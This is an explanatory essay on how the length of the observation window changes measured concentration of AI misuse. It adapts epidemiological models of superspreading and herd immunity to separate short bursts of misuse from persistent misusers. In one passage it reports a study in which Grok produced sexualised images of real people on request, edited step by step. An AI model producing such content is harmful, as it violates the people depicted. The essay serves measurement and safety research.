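# Bursts and persistent misusers: choosing the time-scale on which AI misuse is measured

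## What is the difference between a burst of misuse and a persistent misuser?

Misuse of an AI system means using it for something its provider forbids, such as writing malware or making sexual images of a real person without their consent. Providers and outside researchers mostly measure it by counting the acts of misuse in a window of time, such as a day, a month or a year. They often divide that count by the number of users active in the window to get a per-user average. A few users tend to be responsible for many of the acts. In a single short window, this pattern looks the same whether it comes from persistent misusers, who misuse the system heavily year after year, or from many people who each go through a burst, a period in which someone's rate of misuse is well above their own long-run level.

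Two hypothetical services each have one million users, all active every week. In any given week, 100 people on each service commit 10 acts of misuse each, and everyone else commits none. On the rotating service, a different 100 people do this each week, and nobody does it in more than one week of the year. On the fixed service, the same 100 people do it every week.

| | Rotating service | Fixed service |
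|---|---|---|
| Misuse acts in a week | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who commit them in a week | 100 | 100 |
| Per-user average, per week | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Misuse acts in a year | 52,000 | 52,000 |
| People who commit them in a year | 5,200 (0.52% of users) | 100 (0.01% of users) |
| Acts per misuser in a year | 10 | 520 |

An analyst who had all 52 weekly tables but could not link a person's records across weeks could not tell the services apart. Yet 520 forbidden answers given to one person may add up to something that 10 answers given to each of 52 people do not. Real services presumably fall between these extremes, and we need a few terms from statistics to work out where.

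### Rates, counts and chance

A person's rate of misuse is how often they tend to misuse a system, and their count in a given month can be above or below that rate. If the rate stays constant and each act is independent of the last, the monthly counts follow the Poisson distribution, the usual benchmark for pure chance. A person with a steady rate of 2 acts a month would then have no acts in about 14% of months and five or more in about 5%. So a month with five acts is weak evidence of a burst, and a month with none is weak evidence that the person has stopped.

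Variance measures how spread out a set of counts is, as the average squared distance from the mean. For Poisson counts, the variance equals the mean. If the variance across users is larger than the mean, the counts are overdispersed, meaning that users differ more than they would by chance if they all had the same constant rate. On both imagined services, the weekly mean is 0.001 and the variance is almost exactly 0.01, ten times as large. If all million users shared a constant rate of 0.001 acts a week, about 999 of them would commit a single act in a typical week, and a user with ten acts would essentially never appear.

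Overdispersion therefore rules out a model in which everyone has the same constant rate and acts are independent, but it doesn't show which assumption is wrong. People's rates may differ, one person's rate may rise and fall, or acts may occur in clusters.

Statisticians often describe unequal rates with the gamma distribution, a family of curves for quantities that cannot fall below zero. Its mean and a shape parameter, k, determine the curve. When k is large, everyone's rate is close to the mean. When k is 1, about 1% of people have a rate below one hundredth of the mean. When k is 0.1, about 53% do, and a small minority have rates high enough to keep the mean the same.

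Counts come from combining the two distributions. Lloyd-Smith (2007), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Negative Binomial Dispersion Parameter*, generated artificial data by drawing a rate for each individual from a gamma distribution and then drawing a Poisson count at that rate. Counts made this way follow the negative binomial distribution, and if their mean is m,

variance = m(1 + m/k).

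With a mean of 2 and a k of 0.5, the variance is 10 and about 45% of people have a count of zero. A Poisson distribution with the same mean has a variance of 2, and about 14% of people have a count of zero. As k grows, the distribution approaches the Poisson. A smaller k means that fewer people account for more of the acts. (Some statisticians use "dispersion parameter" for 1/k, which is larger when the acts are more concentrated.) *Estimating the overdispersion in COVID-19 transmission using outbreak sizes outside China* (Endo, Abbott and colleagues, 2020) put k at around 0.1 for the spread of that disease, which suggested that about 10% of infected people caused 80% of onward infections.

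Rearranging the formula gives k = m²/(variance − m). For a single week, k is about 0.0001 on both services. For the whole year, it is still about 0.0001 on the fixed service but about 0.006 on the rotating one. These values only summarise a mean and a variance, since counts that are always 0 or 10 do not follow a negative binomial distribution. They do show that a value of k means little without its window. The gamma distribution describes who has a high rate during that window, but not whether the same people will have a high rate in the next one.

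### The persistent rate and the drift back to it

A person's persistent rate is their average rate of misuse over a long time. Persistent heterogeneity is the variation in this rate between people. On the fixed service, 100 people have a persistent rate of 10 acts a week and everyone else has a rate of zero. On the rotating service, if everyone eventually takes a turn, every user has the same persistent rate of 0.001 acts a week, so there is no persistent heterogeneity. But at 100 new people a week, it would take about 190 years for all one million users to take a turn. When bursts are that rare, the persistent rate is an expected value that almost no user's actual record will resemble.

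The distinction comes from work on epidemics. *Time-dependent heterogeneity leads to transient suppression of the COVID-19 epidemic* (Tkachenko, Maslov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a decision to attend a large party, which adds to persistent heterogeneity only if it is part of a recurring pattern. The same test works for misuse. Someone who spends one weekend getting a chatbot to write phishing emails, and never does it again, has had a burst of misuse, but someone who does so every few months is a persistent misuser with a modest rate, even though most of their weeks include no misuse. One person's record can therefore contain both bursts and persistence.

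The remaining term is the correlation time, the time it takes a person's current rate to drift back towards the persistent rate. Tkachenko, Maslov and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic social behavior coupled to COVID-19 dynamics leads to waves, plateaus*, modelled social activity as a quantity that random shocks push up and down while a steady pull draws it back to each person's own average. If the correlation time is τ, the rate to expect after a time t is

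persistent rate + (current rate − persistent rate) × e^(−t/τ).

After one correlation time (τ), about 37% of the gap between a person's current and persistent rates remains on average. If τ is 30 days, someone with a persistent rate of 1 act a month who is currently committing 10 a month would be expected to commit 4.3 a month after 30 days and 1.4 after 90. The 30-day figure was an assumption about face-to-face contact. Studies of communication networks have put the equivalent figure anywhere from days to months, so applying it to AI misuse would require data.

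### Three layers of variation

Misuse can also vary within a single session. A user whose request the model refuses may rephrase it and try again within a minute, perhaps ten times in one sitting. Misuse counts therefore combine at least three kinds of variation: repeated tries within a session, spells of misuse that last days or weeks, and lasting differences between people.

Telephone records show the same layering, and researchers have studied them for much longer. Saramäki and Moro (2015), in *From seconds to months*, review that work and describe a distinct cluster of calls that follow another call by 20 to 30 seconds, roughly the time it takes to ring someone back or pass the news on. On a longer scale, people make calls in quick runs with long silences between them. People also differ widely in how much they use the phone. Pooling the gaps between everyone's calls therefore mixes heavy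 and light callers and produces a wide spread of gaps, which is easy to mistake for burstiness. The standard remedy is to group people by their total number of calls and divide each gap by the group's average gap. The distributions of gaps for busy and quiet callers then nearly coincide, except at the shortest gaps, because the delay of 20 to 30 seconds doesn't depend on how much a person calls. The quick runs and long silences remain after this correction, so differences between people cannot account for them.

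Grouping misuse requests into sessions can change the result even before the analyst chooses between weeks and months. Suppose that every ten-act week on the two imagined services consists of ten rephrasings of one request in a single evening, and the analyst counts sessions instead of requests. Each misuser then has a weekly count of 1 and everyone else has 0, so the variance is practically equal to the mean. The weekly table no longer shows overdispersion, even though the same 100 people still come back every week on the fixed service.

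Real conversations contain this kind of repetition. Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*, studied sexualised images of real people that users of X obtained from Grok, the social network's built-in chatbot. Users often asked for changes in small steps, such as opening a shirt, then changing the outfit, then altering the pose. Three quarters of the confirmed conversations combined two or more kinds of edit. The researchers counted conversations, so all the steps within one conversation counted as a single act.

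The burst, the middle layer, has no such natural unit. It might begin when someone reads about a new way round the safeguards or falls out with a former partner, and it ends when the person loses interest or gets what they wanted. The analyst partly chooses where one burst stops and the next begins.

There is good evidence of lasting differences between users, at least in ordinary use. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot over six months of 2024 and found that individual habits barely changed. People who became heavy users already behaved differently in their early conversations, and the differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes within individuals over time. The user population as a whole shifted about three times as much as individuals did, because newcomers differed from those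 who had joined earlier. A trend in the totals can therefore appear when hardly anyone has changed. Because the study measured features such as task type and sentence length, it makes lasting differences in misuse plausible but does not show how large they are.

### What counts as an act, and who counts as a user

From here on, a misuse act is one request or session, counted by a stated rule, in which a user seeks or obtains help that the provider forbids. The choice between "seeks" and "obtains" can change the count a good deal. Fontana and colleagues required both the user to ask explicitly for a sexualised image of a real person and Grok to produce it, so someone whom Grok refused ten times would have a count of zero. Checking also affects the count. An AI model flagged 2,643 conversations as meeting the rule, and a human reviewer confirmed 1,526.

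The same study labels anyone with two or more confirmed cases a repeat requester, and 170 of the 839 users with confirmed cases met that definition. Because the data covered only 37 days, a repeat requester may be a persistent misuser or someone in the middle of a single burst.

The term "user" is also imprecise, because systems record accounts and devices rather than people. For Copilot, Hicke and Tomlinson identified users by account logins and browser cookies. For WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, they had only scrambled internet addresses, which they consider far less reliable. They discarded 3,099 of these addresses, which accounted for 677,000 conversations, because the traffic was so heavy or varied that it probably came from shared networks.

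Providers also report enforcement by number of accounts. Anthropic (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026. It can act against accounts for reasons that include breaching its terms of service or its rules on supported regions, so the figure is not a count of misusers or of acts of misuse.

People with no misuse acts belong in the data too. In Lloyd-Smith's simulations, leaving out some of these people raised the estimate of k, which makes acts look less concentrated than they are. Larger samples did not remove the error. An analyst with records of only flagged accounts faces an extreme version of this problem. Linking records over time is even harder when one person holds several accounts. If the 100 misusers on the fixed service each opened a new account every Monday, their records would look exactly like those of the rotating service.

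## Why did epidemiologists separate short-run from persistent variation?

In many outbreaks, a few infected people cause most of the new infections, which epidemiologists call superspreading. Epidemiologists usually measure how well a disease spreads by its basic reproduction number, R0, the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, Lloyd-Smith, Schreiber and colleagues (2005) warned in *Superspreading and the effect of individual variation on disease emergence* that this average can hide large differences between people. They applied the gamma and negative binomial distributions from the first section to the number of people each person infects, and used k to measure how unevenly infections are spread across those people.

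Widely used estimates of k for COVID-19 ranged from 0.1 to 0.3. Endo and colleagues reached the lowest by comparing the imported and local cases that countries had reported by 27 February 2020. The United States had 56 imported cases and 2 local ones, while Italy had 3 imported cases and 121 local ones. The American figure is easier to explain if most arrivals infected nobody and a few infected many than if every arrival infected two or three people. The researchers checked whether patchy testing or the quarantine of travellers could explain the contrast, and neither changed the estimate much.

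*Superspreading and heterogeneity in transmission of SARS, MERS, and COVID-19*, a systematic review, collected 45 estimates of k for COVID-19, ranging from 0.009 to almost 5. Of the 27 that covered a whole study population, 22 were below 1. Transmission was clearly uneven, but researchers disagreed about how uneven it was.

All of these counts also cover a very short window. A person with COVID-19 is highly infectious for about two days, and researchers usually see only one such window per person. A high count might come from a bartender who meets hundreds of people every week, or from a retired accountant who went to one wedding while infectious. This ambiguity did little harm while researchers used k only to describe outbreaks, but it became important in 2020, when they began to use variation between people to predict when the epidemic would stop.

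### Unequal exposure and herd immunity

The herd immunity threshold is the share of the population that must be immune before an epidemic shrinks without restrictions. Suppose everyone is equally exposed and each infected person would infect 2.5 others on average if nobody were immune (R0 = 2.5). Once 60% of people are immune, each infected person infects only one other on average, so the threshold is 60%. The general formula is 1 − 1/R0.

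Unequal exposure lowers the threshold because the epidemic reaches the most exposed people first. Someone with many contacts is more likely to catch the disease early and would also have passed it to more people, so their immunity slows the spread more than an average person's would.

*A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity* (Britton, Ball and Trapman, 2020) modelled a population in which half of people had a normal number of contacts, a quarter had half as many and a quarter had twice as many. The model also divided people into six age groups, with contact rates taken from a survey. At an R0 of 2.5, these differences lowered the herd immunity threshold from 60% to 43%. When the threshold was reached, 72% of the most active people aged 20 to 39 had caught the disease, compared with 27% of the least active people of the same age. Differences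 in social activity alone lowered the threshold to 46%, while differences in age alone lowered it only to 56%.

These activity groups were arbitrary, and Britton and colleagues offered the 43% as an illustration, not as a best estimate. They also kept each person in the same group throughout, and wrote that the effect of letting people change their activity was unknown. That effect could be large, because if the most active quarter in March mostly stay home by September, their immunity no longer protects the people who have become the most active.

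### The immunity factor

In their work on transient suppression, Tkachenko and colleagues summarised the whole effect of unequal exposure in one number, the immunity factor λ (lambda). If S is the share of people still susceptible, and their susceptibility follows a gamma distribution, the number of people whom an average infected person infects is

current reproduction number = R0 × S^λ.

With equal exposure, λ is 1. With a λ of 4, the first 1% of the population to catch the disease lowers the reproduction number by about 4%. Setting the reproduction number to one gives the herd immunity threshold:

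threshold = 1 − R0^(−1/λ).

| Immunity factor λ | Basis | Threshold if R0 = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal exposure | 60% |
| 2 | Long-run estimate by Tkachenko and colleagues | 37% |
| 4 | First wave in hard-hit US cities | 20% |
| 7 to 20 | k of 0.3 to 0.1 from superspreading | 12% to 4% |

The last row comes from treating superspreading as a lasting trait. Suppose k describes how unequally susceptible people are. The early loss of the most susceptible people then adds 1/k to λ. If these people are also the most infectious, in exact proportion, their loss adds another 1/k, so

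λ = 1 + 2/k.

A k between 0.1 and 0.3 gives a λ of roughly 7 to 20, which Tkachenko and colleagues called unrealistically high. They objected that counts from superspreading events include a lot of short-run variation, such as an infectious person happening to attend a large gathering. That person may have an ordinary social life and may have been no more likely than anyone else to catch the disease.

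Oz, Rubinstein and Safra (2021) did make this substitution in *Heterogeneity and Superspreading Effect on Herd Immunity*. They derived the same threshold formula, used an R0 of 3 and a k of 0.1, and got a threshold of about 5%. That figure is very hard to believe, because antibody surveys from the spring and early summer of 2020 found that about 23% of people in New York City, and a similar share in Lombardy, had already had the disease. An epidemic can run past its threshold because people already infected at that point still infect others, but Oz and colleagues found that this would at most roughly double the total.

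Tkachenko and colleagues estimated lasting differences between people from studies that had recorded face-to-face contacts with wearable sensors, phone apps and surveys. The amount of contact per person roughly followed an exponential distribution, which is a gamma distribution with a k of 1. On its own, this would make λ equal to 3. They settled on about 2, because people catch and spread the disease mostly when they are unusually active. How infectious someone is then depends more on their activity that week than on their long-run average, so the second 1/k term in λ nearly disappears. The estimate assumes that short-run variation is much stronger than persistent variation, and that people with higher average activity also have larger fluctuations.

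### How a wave can end without herd immunity

Short-run variation affects the course of an epidemic only if it lasts about one generation interval, the time between a person's infection and the infections they cause. For COVID-19, this is about five days. Going to a single party raises someone's risk of catching the virus but not their risk of infecting others five days later, while a month of frequent socializing raises both. In the model of drift from the first section, about 85% of the gap between someone's current and persistent rates remains after five days if the correlation time is 30 days, but less than 1% remains if it is one day.

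During a fast first wave, the disease therefore removes people who are socially active at the time, whatever their long-run habits. λ temporarily exceeds its long-run value, and the wave can stop early. Tkachenko and colleagues called this state "transient collective immunity".

They estimated the temporary λ from the first wave in the United States. For New York and Chicago, they fitted an epidemic model to hospital admissions, intensive-care occupancy and daily deaths to estimate the reproduction number and the share of people still susceptible over time. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the formula above is a straight line with a slope of λ. The slope for New York was 4.5, and Chicago showed a similar pattern over a narrower range. Correcting for changes in people's movements with Google location data lowered the estimate to 4.1. They also compared all the US states on a single date,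 using figures from another group's model, and found a slope of 5.3. Following the ten hardest-hit states and the District of Columbia through time gave 4.7, plus or minus 1.5.

These slopes could be too steep. The researchers used data from after the stay-at-home orders began and before officials relaxed them, to keep the effect of the restrictions roughly constant. But people may also have become more careful as deaths rose, and the places with the most infections had the most deaths. Greater caution would lower the reproduction number, just as a high λ does. The mobility data capture only part of this caution, because they show where people go but not whether they wear a mask or keep their distance.

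If the estimates are right, New York shows how a wave can end without lasting protection. Tkachenko and colleagues estimate that between about a quarter and 30% of New Yorkers had been infected by early June 2020. With a λ of 4, that would have cut the reproduction number to between 24% and 33% of its original value. If R0 was 2.5, each infected person would then have infected 0.6 to 0.8 others, and the outbreak would have shrunk even without restrictions. With a λ of 2, the reproduction number would have fallen only to 50% to 58% of its original value, and each infected person would have infected about 1.3 to 1.5 others. As people's social lives changed, λ would have fallen from 4 to 2, and the epidemic could have grown again even though nobody had lost their immunity.

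Their projections used data up to June 2020 and included a worst case in which both cities dropped every restriction in the middle of that month. In that scenario, if everyone was equally exposed, New York would have had a second wave with about 35,000 more deaths. With a λ of 5, neither city would have had a second wave that summer. Neither city had one, but this is weak support for a high λ because many people kept wearing masks and keeping their distance. Second waves arrived in both cities in late autumn.

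To isolate the effect of short-run variation, the researchers also simulated a population in which everyone had the same long-run average activity, but current activity differed widely between people and changed over about 150 days. R0 was 2.5, and restrictions cut transmission by 30% for the first 100 days. The epidemic did not return immediately when the restrictions ended, but a second wave and then a third came later, as less active people who had escaped the first wave became more active. The epidemic stopped when close to 60% of people had been infected. That is also the threshold when everyone is always equally active, so short-run variation had split the epidemic into waves without lowering the threshold.

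Other mechanisms can produce later waves. *Immune life history, vaccination, and the dynamics of SARS-CoV-2* (Saad-Roy, Wagner and colleagues, 2020) modelled fading immunity, seasonal changes in transmission and intermittent restrictions. Repeated waves appeared in a model that treated everyone as alike, and adding differences between people did not change the overall pattern. The return of COVID-19 rules out lasting herd immunity after the first wave, but it doesn't show that changing social activity caused the later waves.

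### A model of changing activity

In their second 2021 paper, Tkachenko and colleagues built the fluctuations into a full epidemic model. Each simulated person's current level of social activity determines how likely they are both to catch the disease and to pass it on. As in the first section, random shocks move this level up and down, and it drifts back to a personal average over the correlation time τ. The shocks are larger for people who are currently more active, and activity never falls below zero. Financial mathematicians model interest rates in the same way.

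The model contains two gamma distributions. The first describes how one person's activity varies over time, with a parameter k0 that is smaller when the fluctuations are stronger. The second describes how personal averages vary across the population, with a parameter κ (kappa) that is smaller when persistent heterogeneity is greater. If the average activity in the population is 1, persistent differences contribute a variance of 1/κ and fluctuations contribute 1/k0. The two add up to the variation at any one moment:

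1/k ≈ 1/κ + 1/k0.

The researchers used a κ of 2 and a k0 of 0.4, so the total is 1/2 + 1/0.4 = 3, giving a k of about 0.33. In this model, five sixths of the variation at any moment comes from fluctuations, and one sixth would remain in people's long-run averages. This split follows from the inputs, most of which the researchers assumed or chose to match other estimates.

| Quantity | Value | Origin |
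|---|---|---|
| Persistent parameter κ | 2 | Assumed, as a cautious alternative to the value of about 1 from contact studies |
| Short-run parameter k0 | 0.4 | Set so that k would match a published superspreading estimate |
| Correlation time τ | 30 days | Assumed |
| Generation interval | 5 days | Approximate value for COVID-19 |
| Long-run λ | 1.7 | Calculated from the other parameters |

A κ of 1 would double the persistent contribution. Keeping κ at 2 but matching a k of 0.1 would instead make fluctuations 95% of the total. The same model of activity can describe how a person's rate of AI misuse changes, although these parameter values do not apply to misuse and misuse has no clear counterpart to the generation interval.

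The next step was to connect activity to infection. As the disease spreads, it removes people with high current activity, and the model tracks this imbalance with a variable called h. New infections push h up, and it falls back towards zero as people's activity changes. Leaving aside restrictions and seasons, the reproduction number is

R0 × S^λ/(1 + h)².

The square arises because fewer highly active people remain to catch the disease, and those who do catch it are less active and infect fewer others. When h is 0.5, the reproduction number is 44% of what it would otherwise be. When h returns to zero, only the lasting effect of S^λ remains. With a λ of 1.7 and an R0 of 2.5, the long-run threshold is about 42%.

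In the simulations, the first wave ended below the long-run threshold, and further waves or a long plateau followed. The approach to the threshold took about five times as long as the correlation time, because only a small part of the population is highly active at any moment and people's activity has to change many times before everyone else is exposed.

Tkachenko and colleagues tested the model on daily deaths in four regions of the United States from July 2020 to February 2021. They chose this period because people's movements changed little and vaccines and new variants had little effect yet. The best-fitting correlation times ranged from 20 to 55 days, and any value in that range fitted well, so the data only loosely support the assumed 30 days. In a stricter test, they fitted the model to deaths in the Midwest up to mid-November and projected the rest of the winter. The projection was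 close to what happened, whereas a standard model in which everyone is alike predicted a peak almost three times too high and about a month too late.

This is good evidence that the standard model lacked something, but the comparison can't show that the missing part was short-run variation, because the standard model also left out persistent differences between people. Neither model let people become more cautious as deaths rose, which Tkachenko and colleagues acknowledged is another plausible explanation for early waves that stop and for long plateaus.

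### The dispute over low thresholds

The size of the threshold had political consequences, because a low one made it more attractive to let the disease spread without restrictions. The opinion article *COVID-19: Rethinking the Lockdown Groupthink* cited the 43% from Britton and colleagues along with two lower estimates, of 10 to 25% and 10 to 20%.

Britton's group and Tkachenko's largely agreed. Tkachenko and colleagues calculated that the three activity groups in Britton's model imply a λ of about 1.5, less than their own long-run estimate of 2. Their formula also gave thresholds within two percentage points of those Britton's group had calculated for the same activity groups. The 43% threshold was reasonable as a long-run figure, but readers could easily mistake it for a forecast.

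The dispute with Gomes's group was more substantial. The group's April 2020 preprint argued that individual variation lowers the threshold, and Tkachenko and colleagues replied that it had assumed far more persistent variation than contact studies support. The published version, *Individual variation in susceptibility or exposure to SARS-CoV-2* (Gomes, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022), reported that the estimates held up whether the data covered one wave or two, and that projections from them were compatible with what happened next. This is a serious reply, because if the first wave had stopped only because of temporary immunity, data from a second wave might have been expected to reveal less variation between people. But it doesn't settle the matter, because each new wave can create its own temporary immunity. In the simulation with no persistent heterogeneity, every wave followed the curve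 for a high λ, so a model with fixed differences could fit each wave well and still put the final threshold too low.

Different causes can produce the same epidemic curve. *Power-law population heterogeneity governs epidemic waves* (Neipel, Bauermann and colleagues, 2020) fitted German data from the first half of 2020 with a model in which people had fixed differences in susceptibility. The model fitted well when those differences were very strong, and at an R0 of 2.5 such a population could have a herd immunity threshold as low as 8%. But the same data were also compatible with a population of identical people whose infections fell because of social distancing. The two explanations imply very different risks once the distancing ends.

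The source of superspreading also matters. *The counterintuitive implications of superspreading diseases* points out that people who spread more virus for biological reasons are not necessarily more likely to catch it, so an epidemic need not remove them early. In *Different forms of superspreading lead to different outcomes*, Kuylen, Torneri and colleagues (2022) simulated Belgium in detail, with people meeting others only in their own households, schools, workplaces and communities. Increasing the variation in people's contacts raised the threshold slightly, from about 59% to 64%, although fewer people caught the disease in total. Increasing the variation in infectiousness lowered the threshold to about 33%. Part of that drop came from outbreaks that died out after a few cases, but the threshold still fell when the researchers excluded them. The result for contacts contradicts the simple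 theory, in which anyone can meet anyone, and suggests that the formula for λ may not hold in a population with a realistic social structure. The simulation kept both kinds of difference fixed for each person, so it did not test the effect of changing activity.

Researchers have not since agreed on a value for persistent variation. Carlsson, Wittsten and Söderberg-Nauclér (2023), in *A note on variable susceptibility, the herd-immunity threshold and modeling*, judged variation in susceptibility almost impossible to measure. They also showed that, for modelling purposes, it is equivalent to giving a fixed share of the population complete immunity from the start. If so, we cannot tell from the number of cases over time which of the two is present. Separating lasting differences from temporary ones requires records that follow the same people for longer than the correlation time. Tkachenko and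 colleagues found that contact studies contained little information of this kind, although they described in detail who meets whom.

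## How does the length of the observation period change the measured concentration?

In the first section, lengthening the window from a week to a year raised k on the rotating service but not on the fixed one. For a service with both bursts and persistent misusers, a simple model of misuse counts shows how concentrated the acts should look in a window of any length.

### A model of misuse counts

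Let m be the average rate of misuse across all users, in acts per day, and let T be the length of the window in days. The model makes three assumptions:

- Each user has a persistent rate. The variance of these rates across users is m²/κ.
- Each user's current rate fluctuates around their persistent rate, with correlation time τ. The variance of these fluctuations, averaged over users, is m²/k0.
- Given the current rate, acts occur independently of one another, as in a Poisson process.

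As in the previous section's epidemic model, a smaller κ means larger lasting differences between people and a smaller k0 means stronger bursts. The epidemic model removed people from the pool once they were infected, but this model leaves users free to commit another act of misuse, so it ignores bans.

Statisticians call this a doubly stochastic process, or a Cox process, because chance affects both the rate and the timing of events at that rate. It is a standard model in other fields. *Constraints on the Origin of Universal $1/f^2$ Photon-Count Spectra at Baseband* (Teich and Lowen, 2026) reports that photon counts from light-emitting diodes, lasers, hot filaments and other sources seemed to follow such a process, with a slowly varying rate. Neuroscientists use it to model the electrical spikes of nerve cells, and they have worked out most of the mathematics needed here.

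### Deriving the variance

Suppose we knew a user's rate at every moment in the window. Adding it up would give the user's expected count. The actual count would vary around that number by chance, with a variance equal to the expected count, as for any Poisson distribution. Averaged over all users, this chance variance is mT. The expected counts also differ from user to user, and the two sources of variance add up:

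variance of the counts = mT + variance of the expected counts.

*Characterizing variability in nonlinear, recurrent neuronal networks* (Hennequin and Lengyel, 2016) uses the same relation for spikes, with both sides divided by the mean. The relation does not require the rates to follow a gamma distribution.

A user's persistent rate contributes that rate multiplied by T to their expected count, so persistent differences between users produce a variance of (mT)²/κ in expected counts. Doubling the window doubles each user's contribution and quadruples this variance.

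Bursts partly cancel out, because a user whose rate is unusually high in March may have an unusually low one in June. In the model of drift from the first section, the correlation between a user's fluctuations at two moments a time t apart is e^(−t/τ). Averaging this over all pairs of moments in the window gives

g(x) = 2(x − 1 + e^(−x))/x², where x = T/τ.

If the window is much shorter than the correlation time, g is close to 1, because the user's rate hardly changes during the window and a burst looks like a lasting habit. If the window is much longer, g is roughly 2τ/T and shrinks towards zero as the window grows. With a τ of 30 days and a window of a year, g is 0.15. The bursts then average out about as much as if each user had six or seven unrelated rates during the year, each lasting equally long.

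The full formula is

variance = mT + (mT)² × [1/κ + g(T/τ)/k0].

The term mT is variation due to chance, the term with κ is persistent heterogeneity, and the term with k0 is short-run overdispersion, which comes from bursts and fades as the window lengthens. Hennequin and Lengyel give the chance and burst terms in a different arrangement, for a single nerve cell whose rate has a correlation that decays exponentially.

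If a service's users commit an average of 2 acts every 30 days, and the epidemic model's values of κ = 2, k0 = 0.4 and τ = 30 days apply, the variance in the number of acts per user over a 30-day window is 11.4. Bursts contribute 7.4 of this, or about two thirds, while chance and persistent differences contribute 2 each. Over a year, the mean count is about 24 and the variance is 544. Persistent differences then contribute 296, more than half of the variance, while bursts contribute 223 and chance 24.

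In a short window, the formula reduces to one that neuroscientists have tested. In *Representation of visual uncertainty through neural gain variability*, Hénaff, Boundy-Singer and colleagues (2020) recorded nerve cells in the visual cortex of macaques and modeled each cell's response as its normal response multiplied by a randomly varying factor, the gain. If the gain changes slowly compared with the counting window, the variance of the count is its mean plus the product of its squared mean and the variance of the gain. Setting g to 1 in the formula above gives the same expression, with 1/κ + 1/k0 in place of the variance of the gain, so counts from a single short window can't separate κ from k0.

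If the correlation time is known, the formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate how much the underlying rate fluctuates from the variance of the counts. Hennequin and Lengyel give the example of a cell that fires 5 times a second on average, with a spike count whose variance is 1.5 times its mean in 50-millisecond windows and a correlation time of 40 milliseconds. Its firing rate must then have a standard deviation of about 8.5 spikes a second. Since this is larger than the mean and a rate cannot be negative, the cell must often be silent. Similarly, if k0 is 0.4 and misuse fluctuates as in the epidemic model, a user with an average persistent rate would spend about 31% of the time at less than a tenth of that rate.

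### Measured concentration by window length

Putting this variance into the first section's formula for k removes both the chance term and the factor (mT)², which leaves

1/k(T) = 1/κ + g(T/τ)/k0.

In this model, k therefore depends on the length of the window but not on how common misuse is. There are 1 + 1/k times as many pairs of acts by the same user as there would be if everyone had the same constant rate. For example, if 1/k is 3, there are four times as many such pairs.

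| Window | g | 1/k | k | Part of 1/k due to bursts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.99 | 2.97 | 0.34 | 83% |
| 7 days | 0.93 | 2.82 | 0.36 | 82% |
| 30 days | 0.74 | 2.34 | 0.43 | 79% |
| 90 days | 0.46 | 1.64 | 0.61 | 69% |
| 180 days | 0.28 | 1.19 | 0.84 | 58% |
| 1 year | 0.15 | 0.88 | 1.14 | 43% |
| No limit | 0 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0% |

These values of κ, k0 and τ come from a model of COVID-19, not from measurements of AI misuse, and they almost certainly understate how concentrated misuse is. If persistent rates followed a gamma distribution with a κ of 2, only about 2% of users would have rates below a tenth of the average, so nearly everyone would be a misuser to some degree. On a real service, most users probably have a rate close to zero, which would make 1/κ much larger. The column for g is more general, because it depends only on the window and the correlation time.

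With these parameters, a short window greatly exaggerates how concentrated misuse is in the long run. The 1/k for a single day is about six times the long-run value, and the weekly value is not much closer. Suppose the rates in each window roughly follow a gamma distribution. An analyst with one day of data would estimate that the most active tenth of users account for about 52% of the expected misuse. Over a year, the most active tenth account for about 31%, and in the long run for about 25%. The daily figure is correct for that day, but it doesn't mean that the same tenth of users will cause half the misuse year after year.

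A one-year window is a big improvement, but 1/k is still 75% above its long-run value. Bursts and persistent differences contribute equally to 1/k in a window of about 266 days. Getting 1/k within 10% of its long-run value would take about eight years, because the burst term shrinks only roughly in proportion to 1/T once the window is long.

Some analysts measure overdispersion by dividing the variance by the mean, a ratio known as the index of dispersion or Fano factor. This ratio can rise even as the acts become less concentrated. In the example with 2 acts every 30 days, it rises from 5.7 over a month to 22 over a year, because it equals 1 + mT/k, and mT, the mean count, grows faster than 1/k falls. Persistent differences keep the ratio rising for as long as the window grows, whereas with bursts alone it would level off at 11 in this example.

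The figures for short windows also depend on how bursts differ between light and heavy misusers. Tkachenko and colleagues assumed, as a simple model, that the variance of a person's fluctuations is proportional to their persistent rate. For misuse, this would be right if heavier misusers have more bursts of the same size. If they have equally frequent but proportionally larger bursts, the variance grows with the square of the persistent rate, and the burst term must be multiplied by 1 + 1/κ. In the table, 1/k would be 4.2 instead of 2.97 for a day, and 1.07 instead of 0.88 for a year. The long-run value would still be 0.5.

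### Faster and slower bursts

The choice of window depends most on the correlation time, τ, which is also the parameter with the least evidence behind it. The next table gives 1/k for three values of τ, with κ fixed at 2 and k0 at 0.4.

| Window | τ = 3 days | τ = 30 days | τ = 300 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2.74 | 2.97 | 3.00 |
| 7 days | 1.81 | 2.82 | 2.98 |
| 30 days | 0.95 | 2.34 | 2.92 |
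| 90 days | 0.66 | 1.64 | 2.77 |
| 180 days | 0.58 | 1.19 | 2.57 |
| 1 year | 0.54 | 0.88 | 2.23 |
| No limit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A τ of 3 days might describe people who try something over a weekend and then lose interest. Bursts and persistent differences then contribute equally to 1/k in a window of about 27 days, and a one-year window gives nearly the long-run value. With a τ of 300 days, 1/k barely changes as the window grows from a day to three months, and bursts still account for 78% of it in a one-year window. The two contributions are equal only in a window of about 7.3 years, which is longer than ChatGPT has existed.

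Even moderate uncertainty about τ noticeably changes 1/k for a year. Over the range of 20 to 55 days that Tkachenko and colleagues found for COVID-19, it varies from 0.76 to 1.14.

When misuse rates change slowly, the distinction between a burst and a persistent misuser also becomes less useful. Someone whose rate stays high for most of a year is a persistent misuser for next month's monitoring, even if their rate eventually falls. The long-run value of 1/k matters for questions about harm over many years, but a provider deciding how many reviewers to hire next quarter needs the value for a quarter.

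A record cannot show fluctuations that last much longer than the record itself. Teich and Lowen ran each experiment for at most 11.6 days, so they could not observe longer fluctuations. In a misuse record of that length, a burst that lasts for months would look like a fixed difference between users. A 1/k that stays flat across short windows is weak evidence of persistent misuse, because a long correlation time produces the same pattern.

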